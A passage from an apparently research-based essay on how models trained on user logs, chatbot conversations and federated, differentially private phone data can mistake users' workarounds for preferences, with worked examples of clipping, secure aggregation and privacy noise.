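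The second case is appointment scheduling. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* notes that medical record systems commonly decide whether to double-book a patient's slot based on the share of appointments the patient has missed. *Development of an evidence-based model for predicting patient, provider, and appointment factors* describes a more elaborate model at one rural health system. Every weekday, the model rates all outpatient appointments for the next two weeks and can recommend up to two extra bookings per doctor per day. The data its developers collected include patients' language and ethnicity.

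If both patients come to a double-booked slot, one has to wait. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* that the most efficient schedule puts the patients most likely to miss appointments in or just after these slots. In the United States, such patients are disproportionately Black, partly because poverty makes it harder to keep appointments. These patients therefore wait longer when they do come, which may discourage them from coming again and make the next prediction worse.

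In experiments by Shanklin and colleagues, waiting times still differed by 10% between racial groups after information such as postcodes and employment was left out, because patients' records of missed appointments also differed by race. When the schedule was planned to shorten the wait of whichever racial group would otherwise wait longest, there was no significant gap, and the schedule was only 1% less efficient. But Shanklin and colleagues relied on other research to argue that longer waits lead to more missed appointments, and they did not follow patients to see whether this happened.

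### When do records of coping teach, and when do they mislead?

Alexa's successes and mistakes came from the same logs. The system learned correctly when customers kept trying until they got what they wanted, but incorrectly when they settled for something else. The other cases differ similarly, depending on whether the record includes what the person originally wanted to do.

| What the record contains | What the person may have wanted | What could reveal it |
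|---|---|---|
| A failed request, then a successful rewording | The same thing both times | The rewording itself |
| A failed request, then a generic one | The first request | Asking whether the result was right |
| A click on the first search result | A result further down | Changing the order for some people |
| An ignored reminder | The reminder at a better moment, or no reminder | The doctor's reason, or a change in timing |
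| A missed appointment | A time or place that was easier to reach | Asking the patient, or offering alternatives |

Hospitals sometimes do investigate why users override alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that asked doctors to check which medicines a patient took at home. It appeared if they opened the list before the pharmacists had finished their part. A model trained to predict overrides might have hidden this alert, but the investigators identified its design as the main problem. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, used a language model to summarise the comments users leave when overriding an alert. These comments can explain an override that the log would otherwise show only as a rejection.

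### Why can outsiders seldom test this?

Companies usually own the logs of their products. Mansoury and colleagues simulated their users because they had no access to a real platform, and Barlacchi and colleagues cite limited access to company data as one reason researchers so often rely on simulations.

People can sometimes share their own data. The Amazon records that Barlacchi and colleagues used came from a project in which 5,027 customers volunteered their purchase histories, along with details such as their age, gender and race. Researchers could similarly collect voice assistant histories from speakers of a particular dialect and ask them which requests had been workarounds. This could show that the logs contained workarounds, but not what a model had learned from them, because only the company can train two versions of its model and give them to different customers.

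A company may not be able to run the full test on its own either. Amazon removed identifying details from the Alexa logs it used for training, which protects customers but makes it harder to compare dialect groups. The company would need volunteers willing to say how they speak and what they had been trying to do.

Hospitals may be a better place to look, since their researchers can sometimes switch a model on and off and publish the results, but even there the evidence is thin. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) found ten studies of AI that improves hospital alerts about medicines. Hospitals had put the AI into practice in only two of them, and none had tested its model on data from elsewhere.

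## Do chatbots trained on conversations have the same problem?

Outsiders can study chatbots more easily than voice assistants because some users have agreed to share their conversations. WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations, came from people who shared theirs in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Researchers have used it to show that a model can improve when trained on users' replies. Others have found that people tend to write to chatbots in English where the chatbots handle local languages badly. But the researchers who trained models did not look for users working around a chatbot's weaknesses, and those who studied language choice did not train a model on the behaviour they found. The claim that a chatbot would learn such workarounds as preferences is therefore an inference, mostly by analogy with voice assistants and recommenders.

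### How a conversation becomes training data

Users reveal much more about a chatbot's answer in their next message than in the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that some users give. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the users' messages in WildChat. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% were retries with feedback, such as a correction or an extra detail, 5% repeated a request without adding anything, and 1% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback.

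This sorting could already hide some workarounds. A message counts as a new request if it changes the subject or substantially rewrites the previous request. Users who give up on a question, or find a completely different way to ask it, could therefore fall into the same category as satisfied users who have moved on. An abandoned chat is even harder to interpret, because people stop typing both when they have what they need and when they lose patience.

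In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found other reasons to be careful. They labelled users' replies in 109 conversations by hand. Complaints and corrections were common, especially late in a conversation, but praise was rare and sometimes misleading. In a collection of conversations from a website where people test chatbots, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get a model to do something harmful, so a developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward some bad behaviour. Training on the content of users' complaints helped a model with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

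Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, describe a method that needs no ratings or labels. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The chatbot answers "Yes, water is wet", and the user complains. The method then works as follows:

1. It takes the conversation so far, the chatbot's answer and the user's next message.
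2. It gives the same model the conversation again, this time with the complaint included as a hint.
3. It goes through the original answer piece by piece and compares how probable the model finds each piece with and without the hint.
4. It trains the model to produce a piece more often if the hint made it more probable, and less often if the hint made it less probable.

The training signal for each piece, usually a word or part of a word, is:

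signal = log(probability with the user's next message ÷ probability without it)

Suppose the model originally gave a 50% probability to continuing after "Yes", but only 5% once it had the complaint. The signal is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, so training makes the model less likely to continue. If the complaint doesn't change a word's probability, the signal for that word is zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. The model's win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test in which an AI judge compares answers, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller, and the model's score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell slightly. This is good evidence that models can learn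 something useful from ordinary conversations, even when nobody has labelled them.

But the method learns only from people who write back. Of the roughly 20,000 selected conversations, about 6,000 ended after the first answer, so the researchers could not use them. When a user's next message changed the subject, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the signals were close to zero, or occasionally slightly positive. If a person drops a question because the answer was useless, the model would learn almost nothing, or become slightly more likely to give the same answer again.

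### What happens to unusual feedback?

Developers often filter feedback before training on it. In one method Jin and colleagues tested, a model rewrites an unsatisfactory answer using the user's feedback and then learns to prefer the rewrite. Without filtering, this improved results on their test of real users' requests by only 2.5 points. Discarding low-quality examples, including rewrites that a *reward model* (a program that rates answers) scored lower than the original answer, raised the improvement to 23.4 points.

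The researchers wanted to remove noise such as harmful feedback and "signals misaligned with common expectations". Much of this should probably be removed. But people whose needs differ from common expectations may also give unusual feedback that is correct, and the researchers did not test whether the filter discarded more of these people's corrections than other people's.

A later experiment gives some reason to worry about this. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models improve faulty answers with and without user feedback. On 1,000 examples from real English conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one. An AI judge then compared the two versions. When only the version with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred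 it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

These figures are approximate because the automatic check for whether an answer had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human reviewers on real conversations. The check agreed well with reviewers in a second experiment, where the researchers had planted the errors, but even there the judge preferred the larger model's corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. The judge may miss problems that the user noticed. If a chatbot handles a dialect badly, a similar model that filters its training data might also fail to recognise a good correction from someone who speaks that dialect.

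Don-Yehiya and colleagues also kept only the feedback that a model classified as applying to everyone who asked the same question, about 48% of the total. This rule makes sense for their example of a person who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, since most people who want pasta don't need it to be vegan. But it could also remove a complaint that matters to every speaker of one dialect and to nobody else.

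All these experiments used public or simulated data, so they don't show what companies do with their own customers' chats. Jin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, wrote in September 2025 that developers still relied mainly on examples labelled by experts. In March 2026, Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote that developers typically discarded conversations.

A chatbot can also carry a mistake from one conversation to the next without retraining. Some products store facts about each user. Jin and colleagues had a model write a profile of each person's preferences from their past chats. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, the profiles described 60% as wanting expert-level answers and 24% as wanting answers beginners could follow. If someone writes short, simple requests because the chatbot misunderstands longer ones, a profile might wrongly describe them as wanting short, simple answers,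 and every new conversation would start from that mistake.

### Do people write in English because it works better?

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed the conversations of 54,841 people who used Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. It compared the share of users in each country who wrote mostly in English with the share of the population who knew English. The share of users was generally lower in Europe and the Americas, but often higher in Asia, Oceania and Africa.

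Languages in which models did badly on a standard knowledge test were rare in the conversations. Most languages with scores below about 65% appeared less than a hundredth as often as English, including widely spoken ones such as Arabic. Scores averaged 64.6% for the European and American languages in the comparison, 58.1% for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% for those of Africa.

We would expect this if people switched to English to get better answers, but Daepp and Slaughter say their study can't establish the cause. People who use chatbots may know English better than their neighbours do. Schoolwork was also an especially common use in poorer countries, and some of these students may have been studying in English. But the study left out anyone with fewer than five conversations, so it would have missed people who tried their own language, got poor answers and left.

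Some users have explained why they write in English. In *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier* (2024), people learning to program reported that English often gave better results, although they could express themselves better in their own language. *Explain in Plain Language Questions with Indic Languages* (2024) asked students in India about writing answers for a model to assess. Ten said they preferred English because they were used to it for technical subjects, and seven thought the model would be less accurate in their mother tongue. Choosing English for the first reason is a preference and for the second is a workaround, but a log would show the same English sentences either way.

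A model that took these sentences literally would learn that the person prefers English. This could matter even if their English is excellent. *CulturALL* (2026) found that translating prompts into English reduced accuracy by 8.08%, to 36.40%, on questions that depend on knowledge of a local culture. Someone who learned to use English for programming might therefore get worse answers if they also used it to ask about a local custom, and a product that switched them to English by default would make this more likely.

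Daepp and Slaughter suggest a better test, which is to check whether people start using a language more after a company releases a model that handles it better. If Swahili speakers switched from English to Swahili soon after such a release, they had probably been using English as a workaround. If they didn't switch, the result would be harder to interpret, as with the better speech recogniser.

Other forms of coping could also mislead a chatbot:

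| What the person does | What a naive model could learn | Basis for expecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Writes in English to get better answers | The person prefers English | Usage records and users' own accounts |
| Avoids their dialect | The standard form is natural to them | Analogy with how people speak to voice assistants |
| Shortens or simplifies requests | They want short or simple answers | Analogy with rewording requests to voice assistants |
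| Avoids a topic after a refusal | They have no interest in it | Analogy with people who stop using a feature |

Refusals made up less than 3% of the chatbots' responses in the conversations that Liu and colleagues examined, and complaints followed refusals no more often than their frequency would predict. This is some evidence that refusals aren't a major source of complaints. But it doesn't show how often people avoid a topic after a refusal, because the log doesn't include questions they never asked.

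### Who has to correct the chatbot?

Users can tell a chatbot when its answers don't suit them, and a chatbot that adapts to each person may then improve. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that this burdens some users more than others. Language models tend to reflect the views of Western, educated and fairly wealthy people. Users who differ from this norm will get more unsuitable answers, so they will have to make more corrections before the chatbot works as well for them. They may also have to reveal more about their identity or beliefs than others do to get good answers.

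Cha argues that users often can't tell whether a correction will affect later answers, and that the company decides what to do with it. So the extra work of correcting the chatbot may not be temporary, even if the people who correct it most would also teach it most. Some users may lose trust and leave before the chatbot improves.

Other users may keep using the chatbot but stop correcting it. Suppose a chatbot's answers suit one person 90 times out of 100 and another person 60 times. If each corrects half of the unsuitable answers, the log contains 5 corrections from the first person and 20 from the second. If the second person later tires of making corrections and corrects only one in eight unsuitable answers, the log contains 5 corrections per 100 answers from each person. The chatbot would appear to have adapted to the second person, although 40 of every 100 answers still don't suit them.

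Cha makes this case in a position paper and does not measure how much correcting anyone does. *Personalization Double Binds*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, provides some related evidence from a survey of 1,200 people in the United States. On a scale from 0 to 10, Black respondents rated their worry about generic answers at 6.2 on average, compared with 4.8 for white respondents. For stereotyped answers, the averages were 6.4 and 3.6. Women worried more than men about both. A person with both worries has no good option, because personalisation may lead to stereotyped answers and turning it off may lead to generic ones.

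Even so, similar shares of every group said they would turn personalisation on. A company that looked only at users' settings would find no difference between the groups and could wrongly conclude that personalisation suited them all equally well.

In a second part of the study, Wang and colleagues asked people to put the same questions to their own chatbots. When ChatGPT users asked for five cuisines to try, 378 of the 387 who got a usable answer were given both Italian and Mexican, and only four were given Ethiopian. This supports the worry about generic answers, though it doesn't show which users would have had to correct them.

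### Can users just say what they want?

Conversation has an advantage over clicks because people can explain what they're doing. If someone writes "I'm using English because your Hindi is poor", a capable model could treat the English as a workaround. Chatbots can also learn quickly from people's responses. In a simulation by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a model learned to write for a user who wanted concise, casual answers suitable for beginners. After 50 exchanges, it beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. When the researchers reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model adapted again, so a mistaken idea of what someone wants doesn't have to last.

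But a language model played these users. It had definite preferences and kept responding, while a real person may not realise that asking differently would work, or may blame themselves for a bad answer, as many of the Gulf Coast speakers in Liang and Wassink's survey did. Real users also often don't know what they can change. In Wang and colleagues' study from April and May 2025, 68% of ChatGPT users did not know that it had a memory they could inspect and edit. When asked to tell a chatbot when to personalise its answers, many people wrote instructions too vague to be useful, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required".

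A model might still work out what people don't say. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial conversations. Each imaginary user spoke two languages, and their earlier messages hinted at how well they knew the second, for example by showing that they struggled with idioms. The user then asked a question that mixed the two. A reply counted as suitable if it was mainly in the user's native language or, for users fluent in both, in the main language of the question.

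The models mostly followed the language of the question. When native English speakers with imperfect Korean asked a question mainly in Korean, a small model called EXAONE gave a suitable reply only about 2% of the time. Over the whole test, which included many easier cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra gave suitable replies 63.2% of the time when it had to infer the user's background and apply an explicit rule about which language to use. This rose to 78.2% when the researchers told it the user's background, so part of the difficulty was inferring that background.

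Special training raised EXAONE's score with new users to 85.4%, but the model then made the opposite mistake. When fluent bilinguals asked a question mainly in their second language, it replied in that language only 38.8% of the time. It had learned not to rely only on the language people used, and often overrode a choice that the test treated as genuine. Training on more examples of fluent users raised the rate to 46.8% but slightly worsened results for other users.

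Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a model can recognise a workaround, but its imaginary users differed in how well they knew a language, and none had switched languages because the chatbot handled their own badly. The definition of a suitable reply was also debatable. When Jang and colleagues asked 25 bilingual people to choose suitable replies, only 70.6% of their choices fitted the definition.

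### Inferring the reason behind the behaviour

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, try to infer people's motives more directly. They say personal assistants often help with the wrong thing partly because of the inversion problem, the difficulty of inferring what people want from what they do. Their system takes screenshots as a person uses a computer, and a language model turns these into short descriptions of what the person did. A second model looks for connections, including contradictions and recurring patterns, and suggests a motive for each group of actions. The same action can support several motives. The system then repeats this step across several days to find motives that recur.

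Nine people rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. They found the inferred motives much more revealing than statements from an existing system that mainly describes behaviour (1.17 against −0.37). They rated the inferred motives as slightly less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), although this difference could have been due to chance.

In a second study, 12 other people rated actions that an AI assistant proposed to take for them. On a scale from 1 to 7, actions based on the inferred motives scored 4.60 for addressing the person's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. These results are encouraging, but they come from small groups of people who had all agreed to let the system record their screens for at least four days.

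Zhao and colleagues report that the system sometimes infers too much from behaviour. It told one participant that cooking with friends conflicted with their research, which led the participant to wonder whether they had a problem. Another participant used the computer during spring break, and the system mistook their holiday behaviour for their normal routine.

Zhao and colleagues did not test whether their system can recognise when someone is coping with a badly designed product. It might attribute the behaviour to the person instead. As an example of a useful inference, they describe someone who switches between three note-taking apps, spends an hour setting up keyboard shortcuts and abandons a half-written outline. They conclude that this person gets more energy from setting up productivity systems than from using them. But a blind person might do the same because none of the three apps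 works properly with a screen reader.

One advantage of the system over an ordinary log is that it can follow a person between apps. It could connect a failed request in one app with the same task done by hand in another, which neither app's maker could do from its own records. To do so, it has to record nearly everything on the person's screen.

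## Why does federated training make the harm harder to see?

A tool that records a person's whole screen can connect a failed spoken request to the typing that followed it. Federated training protects users by keeping such records away from the company that trains the model. But without a central log, engineers can't look for workarounds by reading raw examples, following one person's failed attempts, comparing groups, or tracing a fault to a particular kind of device.

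### One round of training

Suppose a company trains a model on people's phones to predict whether they will speak or type their next request. The phone of the person with the timer has stored several failed spoken requests, each followed by a typed one that worked.

A round begins when the server selects phones that are charging, idle and on wi-fi. Typically at least 5% of them drop out, so the server starts with more than it needs:

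phones at the start = reports needed ÷ (1 − share expected to drop out)

For 1,000 reports and a dropout rate of 10%, the server would start with about 1,110 phones. If it closes the round as soon as 1,000 have reported, it favours fast phones and, as Kairouz and colleagues point out, those with good connections and little data to process. Phones have to be charging to take part, so depending on the time of day, a round may include many people who work days and few who work nights, or the reverse. The engineer can't easily tell which users are missing.

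The engineer can't follow anyone from one round to the next either. The server doesn't identify phones individually, and most phones probably contribute to a given model only once. A phone may hold the whole history of how its owner gave up on speech, but the engineer never sees it.

Each selected phone then trains the model on its own data and computes an *update*, a list of changes that would make the model predict those data better. The engineer writes the program that does this but can't read the examples it uses. According to Kairouz and colleagues, this makes even simple bugs hard to find. If faulty software ran people's words together, an engineer with a central log could see it in the data, but a federated server can't detect it directly. A workaround is even harder to spot, because a typed request looks normal to anyone who can't see the failed requests before it.

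Before the server combines the updates, *clipping* limits their size. If the limit is 1 and an update has a length of 4, clipping multiplies every number in it by a quarter. This keeps any one person from influencing the model too much. But a large update can mean that the model fits someone badly, and after clipping it is no larger than many others. Some defences against faulty or malicious phones discard updates that are far from the typical one, and Kairouz and colleagues warn that these defences may treat unusual users' updates as noise.

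Secure aggregation then hides the individual updates from the server. In a common method, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three phones have the values 1, 0 and 1. The first and second share the number 17, the first and third share 5, and the second and third share 8. The first phone sends 1 + 17 + 5 = 23, the second sends 0 − 17 + 8 = −9, and the third sends 1 − 5 − 8 = −12. The server adds these up and gets the correct total, 2, but can't work out which phone had which value. Real systems use far larger random numbers and have to handle phones that drop out halfway.

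If speech recognition fails on one model of phone because of its microphone, an engineer with central logs could check whether failures correlate with phone model. Kairouz and colleagues note that this may be hard or impossible in federated training when contributions are anonymous, short-lived and visible only as a total. The engineer would have similar trouble discovering that speakers' accents caused the failures.

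Random noise, added to the total or to each phone's contribution, provides differential privacy. The guarantee compares what could happen with and without one person's data. For any possible result:

chance of the result with the person's data ≤ e^*ε* × chance of it without them + *δ*

The same must hold if "with" and "without" are swapped. *ε* (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*, and *δ* (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. With an *ε* of 0.1 and a *δ* of 0, one person's data can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy but requires more noise, which makes it harder to compare small groups.

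Finally, the server uses the noisy total to update the model. After enough rounds, engineers test the model on phones kept out of training, then try it on some users before releasing it to everyone. Kairouz and colleagues warn that bias from training may be hard to detect in these tests, since they typically run on the same system. If slow phones rarely finish a training round, they may rarely finish a test either. Even a representative test would not reveal workarounds, since a model can score well by predicting them.

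### How much does the noise hide?

Suppose 100 devices belong to speakers of one dialect. In an ordinary month, 20% of users abandon voice commands, so the company would expect 20 of these speakers to do so, but 30 do. With exact counts, this would be fairly good evidence that something is wrong, since chance alone would produce 30 or more only about 1% of the time.

Now suppose the company gets only a private count with an *ε* of 0.1. One device can change the count by at most 1, so the standard method adds random noise with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ *ε*, or about 14, which is larger than the excess of 10. The noise has about an 18% chance of raising a normal count of 20 to 30 or more, and the same chance of lowering the worrying count of 30 to 20 or less.

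The noise in the total stays the same as the group grows, while the excess grows with it:

| Devices in the group | Normal number who abandon voice | Actual number | Excess | Noise added to the total | Total noise if each phone adds its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 14 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 300 | 100 | 14 | 316 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 14 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 14 | 3,160 |

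With 100,000 devices, noise of 14 is negligible next to an excess of 10,000.

The last column shows *local* differential privacy, a stricter arrangement in which people don't have to trust anyone else to add the noise. Each phone gives the true answer 52.5% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, and the analyst corrects for this afterwards. The total noise then grows with the number of phones, although more slowly than the excess does. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) judges local privacy for each user's whole data currently impractical in federated training on phones, because every phone has to add its own noise. Simple counts are easier, but even here an excess of 10,000 is only about three times the noise.

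Apple has found at least one interface problem under local differential privacy. In a passage that MacStories quotes, Apple credits its local algorithm with discovering that people were accidentally pressing the left-most suggestion above the iPhone keyboard, which added a space to their word instead of the letter they wanted. The mistake was presumably common among all kinds of users, so it stood out in the overall statistics.

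A problem that affects one group may not stand out in the total, even if the group is large. Suppose the 100,000 dialect speakers are among 10 million users, and 30% of them abandon voice, compared with the normal 20% of everyone else. Then 2,010,000 users abandon voice instead of 2,000,000, or 20.1% instead of 20%. The noise is irrelevant here, but an engineer would be unlikely to investigate a difference of 0.1 percentage points. If the engineer could split the count by dialect, the gap between 30% and 20% would be obvious.

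The engineer also has to know what to count. Someone reading a central log might notice a run of failed requests followed by typing and wonder why. To count this pattern privately, someone has to suspect it first and write a program that looks for it on each phone. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) lists questions that developers can't answer just by knowing that a model is running on people's phones. One is whether people ignore correct suggested replies because the replies are socially awkward. A count of ignored replies would not answer this unless someone had already thought of awkwardness as a possible reason and found a way to measure it.

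Guessing also uses up the privacy budget. If the company allows a total budget of 1 for these data, it can ask ten separate questions at 0.1 each before it has to stop. Splitting one count among groups that don't overlap uses no extra budget, because each device appears in only one group. So for products with many users, missing group labels and not knowing which question to ask are usually bigger obstacles than the noise.

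### Why the group labels are missing

Most methods for checking fairness compare groups, so they require knowing who belongs to which group. Kairouz and colleagues note that this information is often unavailable in federated learning. A keyboard app has no particular reason to know its user's race, dialect or disability, and many people would object if it did. Apple's *Device Analytics & Privacy* (2025) says that the analytics data iPhones send does not personally identify their owners. Sharing this data is also optional, and people who hide their activity from relatives may be less willing than others to share it with a company.

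Rough substitutes exist, such as a phone's language setting or region, but they are least useful for differences within a language. For example, an Indian engineer in Chicago and their neighbour may both set their phones to American English.

Shared phones create another problem. Federated systems usually treat each device as one person, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* calls the device a natural unit of privacy because the data are already separated that way. Kairouz and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of one person per device often fails, especially outside the West. When relatives share a phone, as in the households that Sambasivan and colleagues studied, the phone combines their behaviour into a single update before sending anything. Even a correct label for the phone's owner would be wrong for some of that behaviour.

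Kairouz and colleagues suggest doing without labels by redefining fairness as "equal access to effective models". A developer would try to make the model work well for every individual, regardless of group. This suits a keyboard, where the aim is just to predict correctly and no prediction is in itself good or bad for the user. But by this definition, a model that always predicts that the person with the timer will type would count as working very well for them.

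### Does privacy cost some groups more accuracy?

Clipping and noise also affect what the model learns, and can affect some people more than others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) gave an early demonstration with handwritten digits in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They kept only 500 examples of the digit 8 in the training data, compared with about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary model still recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With differential privacy, accuracy fell to 77% for the 8s but only to 98% for the 2s.

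Clipping or noise alone reduced accuracy on the 8s only to 93%, so most of the damage came from combining them. Early in ordinary training, the 8s required corrections at least four times as large as those for the common digits. Clipping therefore removed more of what the model could have learned from the 8s, and the noise obscured much of what remained. A typical batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, too few for the noise to average out.

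The same thing happened with dialects. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained models to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 in standard American English and 1,000 in African American English. All the models learned the standard tweets almost perfectly, but privacy protections reduced accuracy much more on the African American English tweets. The drop may be a different size on real tweets, because the researchers made the task easier by adding a telltale emoji to 90% of the tweets they used.

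Their federated experiment is the one most like a phone keyboard. They used a month of posts by 80,000 Reddit users to train models that predict the next word. The private and ordinary models both got about 18% of words right overall. But the private models were less accurate for people who used between 500 and 1,000 different words, and much more accurate for people with very small vocabularies. The private models had learned to concentrate on very common words. An engineer who compared only the overall scores would have concluded that privacy didn't reduce accuracy.

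Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain that posts using popular words produce small, similar updates, so clipping and noise hardly affect them. More complex posts produce larger updates, which are affected more. If this also holds for speech, clipping could favour workarounds over the behaviour they replace. Someone who puts on a standard accent sounds more like the majority, so their recordings would produce small updates that pass through intact, while their natural speech would produce larger updates that clipping would shrink. The experiments did not test this. The effect could be helpful when the workaround is rare. In the case of the family who mispronounce their relatives' names, the model would be less likely to learn the wrong pronunciation.

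Privacy methods do not always reduce accuracy more for the smaller or worse-served group. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found a case in which accuracy fell more for men than for women, although the original model had been less accurate for women. The paper suggests that the result depends on the model, the privacy method, the size of each group and the complexity of its data.

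Recent experiments confirm that the effect varies. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) trained models on six datasets with an *ε* of 5, a much weaker privacy guarantee than an *ε* of 0.1. Differential privacy reduced overall accuracy on all six datasets. It significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four, including one where the groups were two digits rather than people.

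One of the remaining datasets, used to predict whether people had jobs, is especially relevant to accessibility because the researchers compared people who have difficulty seeing with people who don't. The gap in accuracy did not widen significantly, but the gap in the kinds of errors did. For example, a model can wrongly predict unemployment more often for one group but make fewer errors of the opposite kind, leaving its accuracy for that group about the same. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the wider gap in errors.

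Other researchers had suggested that the unequal effect mostly disappears if developers choose training settings specifically for the private model. Demelius and colleagues found that this raised overall accuracy on all six datasets but narrowed the accuracy gap on only three. On the employment data, it improved none of their fairness measures.

Theoretical work has begun to explain these differences. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) attributes the unequal harm to how strong each group's distinguishing features are, how much clipping shrinks its updates, and its share of the data. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) analyses how privacy changes the differences between groups' data and concludes that it can harm or help fairness, depending on those data.

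One possible remedy is to model each group separately. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) tested this for artificial data meant to resemble real records. Separate models generally made the quality more equal, but under strong privacy they disadvantaged the smaller group, because the noise was larger relative to its data. Another remedy is to set a minimum for the clipping limit, which adjusts during training. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) reports that this significantly improved accuracy for the worst-served class.

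Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a robust training method that gives extra weight to people the model serves badly. Such weighting is harder to combine with differential privacy because, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out, the usual guarantee assumes a fixed limit on each example's influence, and extra weight can exceed that limit.

### What Google and Apple train this way

Google has used federated learning on Android to predict the next word, suggest emoji, select text and propose replies to messages. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system that Google now uses for its Gboard keyboard. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it instead of computing updates themselves. The training runs on Google's servers inside *trusted execution environments*, protected hardware designed to keep the data hidden even from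 the people who operate it. Before uploading anything, a phone checks that a public register lists the programs allowed to process its data. Outsiders can inspect these programs but not the data.

The comparison with the old system includes unusually detailed figures on device selection. Under the old system, Google trained a Japanese language model for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 devices in each round. During that time, 35.5 million devices were available at some point:

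| What happened to the device | Number of devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed to the model | 8.5 million | 24% |
| Never received any work from the server | 20.5 million | 58% |
| Received work but never finished it | 6.5 million | 18% |

Devices were more likely to take part if they were available often, or at times when few others were. With the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them equally. Interruptions became rare because each phone had much less work to do.

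This is a large improvement for people whom the old system left out by accident. Most of the available devices that still did not contribute had no eligible data. Daly and colleagues don't describe the owners of these devices, but they probably include anyone who had given up on the feature, and better scheduling can't recover data from people who have stopped using it. The new system also trains on the workarounds of everyone it adds, and engineers still can't read them.

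Google tested an English model from the new system on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The model needed only a third of the production model's privacy budget, by the measure Daly and colleagues use. People typed about as fast as before and changed the keyboard's suggestions about as often. These are good measures of whether the keyboard got worse overall, but people who settle for the standard words it suggests would type quickly and change nothing, so they would look well served.

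Apple also uses private federated learning for models that depend on user behaviour. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, by Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, describes training a model that selects apps, and reports that this could improve the model's accuracy by adapting it to changes in what users do. Some of those changes could be workarounds. If a person stops using an app because it doesn't work with their screen reader, the model could adapt by selecting it less often, and might continue to do so after the developer fixes the app.

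Apple does not train the large models behind Apple Intelligence, its set of generative features, on users' interactions, but it does collect private statistics from people who opt in. To learn which custom emoji people request, it polls random phones about fragments of text, and some phones send random answers. Hundreds of people have to use a term before Apple can discover it. This protects a person with a unique request, but it also keeps Apple from learning about a problem that affects only a few dozen people.

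For email summaries, Apple has used a language model to write artificial messages. Each participating phone compares some of them with a sample of its owner's recent emails and reports the closest match, adding noise to hide the individual choice. Apple can then use the messages chosen most often for training or testing. If none of the messages resembles the way a person writes, the phone still picks one, which could make that person's writing look more standard than it is. As of September 2026, Apple still described its data collection for these features as optional and limited to overall trends.

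Federated training on user interactions can also be less private than it appears. *RAIFLE* (Pham, Kulkarni and Houmansadr, 2025) showed that a server that controls the items users interact with can manipulate those items to make users' private interactions easier to reconstruct.

### Would central logs solve the problem?

Logs on a company's own servers don't record what people wanted either, as Alexa's mistaken rewrites showed. Reading examples from the logs helps only if someone reads the ones that reveal the harm, and a company with millions of customers can read very few of its examples.

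Central logs let an engineer who becomes suspicious go back and look at what happened before the typing. With federated training, the engineer has to decide in advance what to ask, and the relevant data may have disappeared from the phones before anyone becomes suspicious. But the people who rely on workarounds may have the most to lose from a central log. For example, a woman who deletes her history to hide it from her family has good reason not to want another copy on a company's server.

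Federated training can also include people whose data a developer could not otherwise use. Kairouz and colleagues cite US laws that restrict the sharing of medical and educational records. Hospitals have therefore often trained models only on their own patients, and these models can work poorly for groups the hospital rarely treats. Federated training lets several hospitals build a model together without pooling their records.

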